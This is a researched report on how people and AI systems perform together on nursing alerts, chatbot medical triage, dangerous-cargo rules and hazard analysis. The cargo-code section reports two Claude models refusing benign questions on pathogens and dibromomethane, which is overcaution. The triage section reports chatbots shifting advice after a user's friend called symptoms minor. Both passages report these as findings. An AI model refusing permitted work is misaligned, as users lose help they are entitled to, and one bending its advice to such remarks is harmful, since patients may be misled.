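AI usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, as the nurse and AI did in the worked example with 120 missed emergencies.

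Deciding tasks asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, and creating tasks asked for an open response, such as a text or an image. Judging whether a patient is in danger is a deciding task. The gain in creating tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine material. In most deciding tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

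The last two rows concern whether people or the AI did better alone, and two tasks from a single research group show the pattern. People identified birds from photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, where people scored 55% and the AI 73%, the two together reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, but their analysis cannot establish this.

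These results do not justify taking the nurse out of the decision. They varied enormously between experiments, and average performance treats all errors alike, while a missed emergency on a ward is much worse than an unnecessary visit. An AI system that is better on test cases may also become worse after a change in equipment, as happened in the Swiss mammography programme, and somebody has to notice. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people alone, and AI helped on average.

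Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each step, so individual numbers may contain errors. The agreement with the earlier result is still informative because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

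In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, whereas in the 2026 analysis explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The 2026 comparison was exploratory.

Explanations can raise average performance but worsen over-reliance if they mainly make the AI more persuasive. Digital Health Insights, a trade site, reports an experiment in which people without clinical training judged skin conditions. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was right but fell by 21.1% when it was wrong, the largest decline for any type of help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones brought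 no significant improvement over no explanation.

### Where US law separates advice from a medical device

In the United States, software that counts as a medical device has to meet FDA's requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

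1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from sensors that measure the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

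Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion. Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because the FDA treats those readings as a pattern, though it treats a single blood glucose result as medical information.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. In one of FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because the professional cannot see which inputs it used, how representative the training cases were, or what drove the recommendation.

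Urgent uses fail the fourth criterion however much the developer discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside device regulation. If the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it is a device. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration is also a device, and is close to what the Ohio State team tested.

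FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The revision moved the 2022 version's limit on urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and that FDA still has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. The consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* also warns developers not to read the move as an exemption for urgent software. National Law Review noted that the 6 January version still mentioned urgent decisions under the third criterion, possibly by oversight. The 29 January correction removed such references from FDA's discussion of the criteria.

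Another part of the revision may matter more in practice. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The guidance gives examples, such as software that recommends a specific antibiotic, but no general test for when only one option is appropriate. A single recommendation could encourage more automation bias than a list would. In the Ohio State study, one prominent prediction outweighed everything else on the screen, which is a reason to worry, but the study did not compare a single prediction with a list.

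The study also bears more directly on the fourth criterion. Participants followed misleading predictions even though they had the patient's data in front of them and some had annotations as well. Giving people the means to review a recommendation therefore does not ensure that they reach an independent judgement. Annotations are only part of what FDA recommends, and fuller information might have helped. FDA would regulate a deterioration warning as a device anyway, so the study does not show that the agency misclassifies such tools.

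The weakness matters most for software that FDA leaves unregulated because the decision is not urgent, such as a ranked list of cancer drugs. Under the law, the developer must intend to enable independent review, and FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to show this. A stricter test would give clinicians wrong recommendations along with the full basis for them, and check whether they decide as well as clinicians who had no software. But developers of simple tools, such as drug interaction alerts, might stop offering them if each one needed a costly trial.

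### Designs that could reduce over-reliance

Explanations are the most common remedy, but evidence from nurses, medical students and the public suggests they are unreliable. Showing how confident the AI is does not seem to work better. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of confidence levels in their 2024 analysis.

Giving the AI and the nurse each the part of the work they do better is more promising than having both judge the whole case. For example, software might track trends across hundreds of readings while the nurse assesses pain, confusion and skin colour. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (g = +0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those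 experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Hospitals can also treat an alert as a reason to check on the patient. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*, a systematic review, describes a team of specially trained nurses at Yale New Haven Hospital who receive phone alerts when a score called the Rothman Index indicates deterioration. They read the patient's record, examine the patient if necessary and work with the ward's own nurses. Clinicians in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* also favoured using models to prompt investigation. Examining the patient gives the nurse information that the software did not have, so the nurse's errors depend less on the software's. But this evidence only describes one team's practice and clinicians' preferences, and does not measure whether over-reliance falls. The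 arrangement also does not help deteriorating patients who trigger no alert, so the ward still needs regular checks that do not depend on the score.

Nurses could also record their own level of concern before they see the AI's. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read the images before switching on the AI's marks, though the trial did not test that step separately. The nurse's first rating would at least reveal disagreements with the AI, and a hospital could send those cases to a second nurse. Recording it would take extra time for every patient, including the many for whom the nurse and the AI agree.

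Rayo's laboratory proposes that a machine should show people where its representation of the world is wrong, even when it cannot detect the error. An early warning display could show the age of each reading and the kinds of patients developers tested the model on. This would help when the data are old or the patient is unusual, but less when the model misinterprets complete data. Rayo says that a design that follows the laboratory's principles probably still isn't ready without testing.

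The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends training in which clinicians practise core skills and learn the limits of AI. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time. Such practice addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but it may do little for automation bias. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

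They propose testing people and software together before a hospital buys the system. In their method, called Joint Activity Testing, people work through cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and the testers report each group separately so that a good average cannot hide the failures. The researchers say they have found significant vulnerabilities in every test so far, though they developed the method themselves and acknowledge that it is slow and expensive. A hospital could use such a test to set a minimum for how well nurses must perform when the AI is wrong. In the worked example, an unaided nurse would catch 80 of the 100 emergencies that the AI misses, so a system with which nurses catch only 16 of them would fail.

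## Chatbots that judge how urgent an illness is

Triage means deciding how soon a sick person needs care and where they should get it. When a caller describes chest pain, a nurse on a telephone advice line must choose between an ambulance, a clinic appointment and a night's rest. Many people now ask a language model instead. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health, according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. A hospital nurse who receives an early warning score can also examine the patient and read the chart. A chatbot usually has only what the user types, and nobody with medical training reads its reply before the user acts on it.

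### Missing facts and unequal errors

Patients often don't know which details matter. Someone with a severe headache may not mention that it began within seconds, and someone with diabetes who feels sick may not have measured their blood sugar. A good triage nurse asks about such details. A model that relies on the patient's first message can give the wrong advice if a decisive fact is missing, even if its reasoning is perfect.

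The two possible errors also have very different costs. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and it can cost a life. Over-triage, the opposite error, mostly costs time and money. Suppose that missing an emergency does k times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, and that p is the probability that the patient has an emergency. The expected harm of staying at home is p × k, and the expected harm of going is 1 − p. Going is the better choice when

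p > 1 / (1 + k)

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, the patient should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%. A chatbot can therefore be right to tell the same patient both "you are probably fine" and "go to hospital now". But a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would be useless, even though it would never miss an emergency.

Triage has all four marks of contextual judgement. Nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, and one fact can change the meaning of another. Being able to speak in full sentences is reassuring in someone with a cold, but less so in someone whose asthma inhaler has stopped helping. Clinicians also disagree about where to draw the line. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians rated psychiatric cases on a four-level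 scale of urgency, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Some illnesses also don't match the textbook description, at least at first.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing the version that ran on a model called gpt-5-mini thinking. Nature Medicine published their results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

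The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each of the 60 cases was, using published guidelines. They settled on one correct level for half the cases and accepted two neighbouring levels for the rest. The researchers then ran each case 16 times, producing 960 answers. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble reaching care, and whether the message included someone else's misleading opinion of the symptoms. The table covers the cases with one correct level.

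| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made the opposite error with 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home, telling them to seek care, usually at a scheduled appointment, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

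The table includes only two kinds of emergency. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers. It did the same for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the body's main artery, it never underestimated the urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing.

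The chatbot's explanations help to show why. The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times without relief, and in one version his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. The chatbot identified the raised level as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Even a modest probability of respiratory failure, well short of proof, justifies a trip to hospital, because missing it would do far more harm than an unnecessary trip. In the ketoacidosis cases it rated too low, the chatbot named the condition correctly but still recommended care outside hospital.

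Adding measurements raised accuracy across the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because normal results stopped the chatbot from sending healthy people to a doctor. Measurements did not help in emergencies. The chatbot rated the urgency too low in 56.2% of emergency answers with measurements and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other people's opinions also affected the advice. Some messages included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others included a false alarm. In the cases with two acceptable levels, the chatbot's advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, a narrow majority that the paper's abstract emphasises. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. So a relative who plays down the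 symptoms can influence the answer, but the test gives little evidence that this put patients in danger. The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases.

More worryingly, context also affected whether ChatGPT displayed a banner with a crisis line in suicidal scenarios. In one, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results, even though normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer. Overall, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions of seven suicidal scenarios.

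### Objections to the test

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In the test, the chatbot had to choose an urgency level based on a single message, and the prompt instructed it to do so even if it would normally ask something first.

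In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that people in a true emergency would be more likely to call emergency services than to consult a chatbot. Another pointed out that the 960 answers are not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly affected the output. This matters most for the emergencies, where 64 answers came from two conditions, so the 51.6% is weak evidence about emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues added the textbook emergencies in response to the reviews. They also argue that real users give less complete information than the test cases did, so the chatbot is unlikely to perform better in real use. But they are assuming that it would not get the missing facts by asking.

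The most detailed criticism came from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 cases, without the variations, to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some prompts kept the original wording, while others presented the same facts in the way a patient might write them. The models either had to choose one of the four levels or could answer freely. Two language models converted the free answers to levels.

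| Wording | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Emergency answers rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed choice | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Fixed choice | 84.4% | 20.8% |

So the same models, given the same facts, missed anywhere from 17% to 50% of emergencies. The effect can also go the other way. In an asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 fixed-choice answers but recommended it in all 25 free-form answers. Therefore, no simple correction can turn a test score into an estimate of real-world performance.

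Every free-text answer counted as a miss was classified as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient could not measure them. This is more urgent than the label suggests. A patient who has a meter and follows the instructions will probably be fine, but one who remembers only "get seen today" may wait too long.

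The asthma case involves a different disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients whom ChatGPT Health rated too low, but the clinician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient necessarily needed the emergency department. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's miss rate falls from 51.6% to about 16%. One clinician's view does not outweigh the guidelines and the judgment of three physicians, but much of the published miss rate depends on this one disputed case.

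Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results cannot show how it would have performed in free conversation. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Records could supply an old diagnosis that the patient forgets to mention, but they would not usually show how the patient has changed in the past hour.

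### Other recent models

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 psychiatric cases. Each message contained every fact needed for the decision and was typically over 500 words long. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 errors, 97% overstated the urgency. They were right about only a fifth of the patients who needed an assessment within a week. Leaning towards urgency is sensible because underrating it does more harm than overrating it, but a service that acted on this advice would need many more urgent appointments.

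The chatbots also rated their own confidence, and it was high in all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that referred low-confidence cases to a person, like the one Dutch researchers tried for mammograms, would have caught none of them.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three other models on breathing problems. Of each model's 50 answers about high-risk cases, the urgency rating was too low in 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. These results show that recent models still miss some emergencies and that the choice of model matters. They don't show whether models have improved since ChatGPT Health, which was tested on different cases with a different scale.

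### What gets lost between the person and the model

OpenAI argues that conversation would bring out the missing facts. In a randomised experiment, also published in Nature Medicine, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford University gave members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to consult a chatbot. According to Riddle, participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, such as going to the emergency department or staying at home. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the problems.

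The 43% alone is not evidence that chatbots made decisions worse, because people also misjudge urgency without them. The conversations are better evidence of the cause. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition. The chatbot told the one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to the emergency department, and told the other, who left that phrase out, to take aspirin and rest at home. Bean says people do not know what to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient would not think to mention.

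Information can also be lost between the chatbot's reply and the user's action. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who cite the Oxford experiment, note that users misapply even correct advice. An invented example shows how these losses combine. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency, and 60% mention the decisive fact to the chatbot. It gives the right advice to 95% of those who do and 30% of those who don't. If 80% of the people who get the right advice follow it, and nobody corrects wrong advice, 552 of the 1,000 act correctly.

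| | Mention the decisive fact | Receive the right advice | Go to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 690 | 552 |
| Model is right 99% of the time when it has the fact | 600 | 714 | 571 |
| Model's questions bring out the fact in 90% of cases | 900 | 885 | 708 |

A chatbot that asks better questions sends 156 more people to hospital, compared with 19 more for one that reasons better. A test in which the message already contains every fact measures only the improvement from better reasoning.

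Current models sometimes ask for information. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% asked the patient at least one direct question, and 60% advised more urgent care if something the model did not know turned out to be true. The researchers propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receive answers written in advance, which would measure whether it asks the right ones. Researchers would still need real users to find out whether people answer accurately and follow the advice.

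Studies of real patients suggest that getting people to follow the advice is a separate problem. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes one study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have needed no visit or found care elsewhere, but the figure is a reason not to assume that patients who receive advice also receive care.

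The review also contains the more reassuring evidence about harm. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% across the studies that measured it, and no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. But several of the studies were small. Even if researchers had followed every patient in a study of 877 assessments and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 300, which would mean thousands of people seriously harmed in a service with millions of users.

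### Doctors' cases, and an assistant in Kenyan clinics

Language models do much better when someone else has gathered the facts. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that leading models have approached or exceeded physicians on tests of diagnostic reasoning, and Riddle mentions studies in which models matched or outperformed doctors. These results are a good reason to take the models' medical reasoning seriously. But when a test uses a written case, a clinician has usually already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to record, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would have gathered those facts itself.

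In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. They studied it at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where staff still assessed patients themselves. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When an officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to the model. A green mark means the model found no concern, and a yellow one offers advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can disagree.

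The alerts cover missing facts as well as bad decisions. For example, the tool raises a red alert if the officer has not recorded the patient's vital signs. The designers first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Moving the check earlier let the officer ask another question while the patient was still in the room.

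Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool in early 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 outside physicians rated a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Compared with the other group, clinicians with AI Consult made:

- 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and examining them
- 10% fewer errors in ordering tests
- 16% fewer errors in diagnosis
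- 13% fewer errors in treatment

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Together with the 16% reduction, this implies that about a third of visits without the tool contained such an error, which left a lot of room for improvement. Errors in gathering facts fell the most, which fits the idea that missing information causes many failures. But the raters saw only the written record, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent gain may come from better documentation.

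It is unclear whether patients recovered faster. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study tested the tool only with GPT-4o, though Penda designed it to be able to switch to a newer model.

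GPT-4o, which was also one of the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test, is older than all the other models in the 2026 triage tests described above. It helped in Nairobi while newer models made mistakes about asthma, but the tasks differed, so these results do not show that it is the better model. At Penda, a clinician collected the facts, could examine the patient again, and made the decision. The clinician could dismiss the tool's false alarms and might notice problems it missed. When a chatbot falsely reassures a person at home, there may be no further check until the symptoms get worse.

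Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that the advice from chatbots is "substantially better than nothing", a relevant comparison for someone who can't afford or reach a doctor. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, sees value in using a chatbot before or after an appointment but discourages people from using one to triage an emergency. Both views are compatible with the evidence. A chatbot can help someone who would otherwise have no advice, but its advice is a poor reason to stay at home with a symptom that could be dangerous.

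Even Penda's arrangement depends on how clinicians treat the alerts. In the first month, clinicians who could see red alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues whose software recorded the alerts without showing them. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their peers in resolving alerts. After that, unresolved alerts fell substantially. But the ranking could strengthen automation bias, because a clinician who correctly rejects a bad alert ranks below one who follows it. A clinic could avoid this by having a senior clinician review a sample of rejected alerts and leaving justified rejections out of the ranking.

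## Language models that look up cargo rules and draft hazard analyses

Safety work in industry often starts from material such as a published rulebook or an engineer's description of a machine. This should suit a language model better than medical triage, where a chatbot has only what the patient types. People already use language models to look up the rules for dangerous cargo, and researchers are testing them on hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm. In both jobs the model's role is advisory.

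### What the cargo code requires

Ships carry explosives, pesticides and lithium batteries under the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code, which the International Maritime Organization revises every two years. The code centres on a list of more than 3,000 entries, each with a four-digit UN number, an official shipping name, and columns for hazard class, packaging and many other details. Stowage rules determine where on the ship a substance may go, for example only on deck, or away from heat and living quarters. Segregation rules determine which substances must be kept apart, and by how much.

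A planner often has to combine information from several places. Deciding what may travel next to a drum of acid, for example, requires the acid's hazard class, any secondary hazards, its segregation codes and the exceptions elsewhere in the Code. If a packer mistakenly puts two incompatible substances in one container, they will stay together at the terminal and on the ship, and a fire at sea is very hard to put out.

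NCB Hazcheck, a British company that trains people in the Code and sells software for checking shipments, receives a growing number of requests to verify answers that came from AI. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, introduced a test called DGEval to find out how good such answers are. Six of the seven authors work for the company, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The test has 1,678 questions in four parts:

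- 520 multiple-choice questions from the company's training courses
- 360 of the same questions without the options, which the model answers in its own words
- 485 lookups in the list, such as the shipping name for UN 0004 (ammonium picrate)
- 313 questions that ask which section of the Code contains the answer

The researchers tested 13 models in April and May 2026, without web search or a copy of the Code. For comparison, they used trainees' first attempts at the multiple-choice questions, which averaged 87.7%. That average omits scores below the 75% pass mark, which the training platform does not record. Thomas and colleagues estimated the missing scores, which lowered the average to 83.8%. The table shows six of the models, each at its highest setting for "thinking" before answering, if it has one.

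| | Multiple choice | Own words | Lookup | Finding the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.8% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 78.8% | 83.7% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% | 62.1% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 66.2% | 44.1% | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| LLaMarine | 35.7% | 40.7% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
| Trainees | 83.8% | – | – | – |

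Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 beat the trainees. LLaMarine, which its developers trained further on maritime regulation, did no better than a general Llama model of the same size. A Gemini model marked the free-text answers and could have favoured Gemini, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also led on the three parts that didn't need a model to mark them.

The last column, which shows how often each model named the right section, matters most to anyone who wants to check an answer. The best model did so only 37% of the time, so users often cannot rely on it to find the passage that would confirm or refute its answer.

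### How a good average can hide a dangerous weakness

Averaged across all the models, scores were 82% to 85% on the course modules about classification and documents, but about 50% on those about stowage and on-board segregation. The lookups show the same pattern.

| Entry in the list | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weight in the lookup score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard class | 74.3% | 100% | 12.8% |
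| Marine pollutant or not | 80.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Stowage code | 39.8% | 51.5% | 2.6% |
| Segregation group | 18.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lookup score of 89.6% therefore includes stowage codes, a field in which it earned barely half the marks. If it had got every stowage code wrong, its score would have fallen only to 88.3%. The five hardest fields together carry less than 12% of the weight, so a model that got all five wrong and everything else right would score about 88%. A shipping company that saw only the overall scores could not tell that model from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

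The company's experts rated the danger weights of the course modules on stowage and segregation at 9 or 10 out of 10, but for the lookups they rated stowage codes at 2 and segregation groups at 1. It is therefore puzzling that Thomas and colleagues write that stowage and segregation carry the highest weights for danger, which is true only of the course modules.

Accuracy also varies with the worker's job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 just reached the pass mark overall, with 75.5%, but it scored 82.3% on questions for people who pack cargo and 70.8% on questions for people who load ships. The Code is a paid publication, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that training texts often mention hazard classes but rarely list stowage codes.

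### Should people keep approval until models score 100%?

Thomas and colleagues conclude that trained people must keep the power of approval until models consistently score 100% in every sensitive area. People don't meet this standard either. The trainees got about one question in six wrong immediately after the course, and the company passes anyone who gets three in four right.

The researchers reply that practitioners at work would consult the Code rather than rely on memory, so their real accuracy should be much higher, and that anything short of 100% is a breach of the rules. This is fair, but models can look up the rules too. When the researchers turned on web search for three small models, GPT-5.4 Mini's lookup score rose from 32.2% to 81.9% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 67.9% to 87.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only about six points, and search made no difference on average on the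 multiple-choice questions. DGEval doesn't compare a person using the Code alone with a person using both the Code and a model, which is the comparison a shipping company needs.

A perfect score would also not show that a model is reliable on stowage codes because, going by the weights, only about 13 of the 485 lookups concern them. A model that gets one stowage code in ten wrong would still answer all 13 correctly about a quarter of the time. The researchers also put each question to each model setting only once, although a model can give different answers to the same question.

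The 100% standard also treats all failures alike. The two Claude models scored zero on four questions they refused to answer, on subjects such as pathogens and the chemical dibromomethane. A refusal is a nuisance, but the user notices it and opens the Code, whereas a wrong stowage code can go unnoticed because it looks exactly like a right one.

The researchers are right that people should keep approving the model's output for now, because even the best model's stowage codes are so poor. The decision to end approval should depend on comparing the errors that reach the ship with and without the model, rather than on a perfect test score. Approval helps only if the person checks the output. The nursing students in the Ohio State experiment followed misleading predictions even with the patient's data in front of them, and a busy clerk may likewise accept a plausible but wrong code.

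Container lines already use conventional software that encodes the Code's rules and is more dependable than a language model. It gives the same answer every time, but it accepts only structured queries, and somebody must update it with each revision of the Code. A language model could turn a customer's email into such a query, and the rule-based software could then determine the stowage code. The model could still misread the email, but a clerk can check a UN number and a shipping name against the shipper's papers more easily than they can check a chain of reasoning about segregation.

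### A small hazard analysis

The Code exists because earlier generations worked out what could go wrong with each substance, but for a new machine, somebody has to do that work from the beginning. One widely used method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Its premise is that many accidents in complex systems happen when parts that each work as designed interact unsafely.

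A water heater is enough to show the method:

1. The analysts name the loss they want to prevent, which here is a scalded person, and the hazard that leads to it, water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C.
2. They draw who controls what. A controller sends a signal that turns on the heating element, and a thermometer reports the temperature back to the controller.
3. They take each control action and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe.
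4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and write a rule that would prevent it.

For the third step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to consider.

| Situation | The controller's "heat" signal | Could it scald someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The water is cold and the controller does not turn on the heater | No |
| Given | The controller turns on the heater when the tank is already at 90 °C | Yes |
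| Wrong time or order | The controller turns on the heater before the tank has filled | Yes, because a little water heats quickly |
| Wrong duration | The controller leaves the heater on after the water is hot enough | Yes |

The fourth step needs knowledge of the actual machine. If the thermometer is in the outlet pipe, the pipe cools when nobody draws water, the thermometer reads 40 °C, and the controller heats a tank that is already close to boiling, even though every part is working. The analysts might then require the heater to switch off whenever the water inside the tank reaches 85 °C, which means installing a second sensor.

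The first row shows why the list of losses matters. Lukewarm water can't scald anyone, but it lets Legionella bacteria grow. If the analysts didn't list infection as a loss, they will miss this hazard even if they work through the table perfectly.

### What language models find and what they miss

Step three is a checklist that a language model can work through. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tried this with an early version of ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater. They asked it 78 questions, such as whether turning on the heater too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90 °C, and classified every word of the replies. About 35% of the words were correct and useful, 38% were correct but not useful, and 27% were wrong. The share of wrong words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which had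 only a few extra valves and a second feedback loop. In one reply, ChatGPT wrongly stated that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water coming out.

The 2023 figures describe a model that is long out of date. The researchers also found that reading the replies, even the wrong ones, led them to think of things they had not considered, and this may still hold for newer models. But because they chose every question themselves, the experiment could not measure how many hazards the model would have missed on its own.

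Researchers have since given models more of the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that models were effective at exploring problems systematically with an STPA checklist, though this was the researchers' own judgement of a worked example. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) covers a narrower task, matching hazards to the losses they could cause. For a radiotherapy system, the model found all the links that experts had marked in the official STPA handbook, but also too many false ones. The researchers also report that their framework found valid links the experts had missed.

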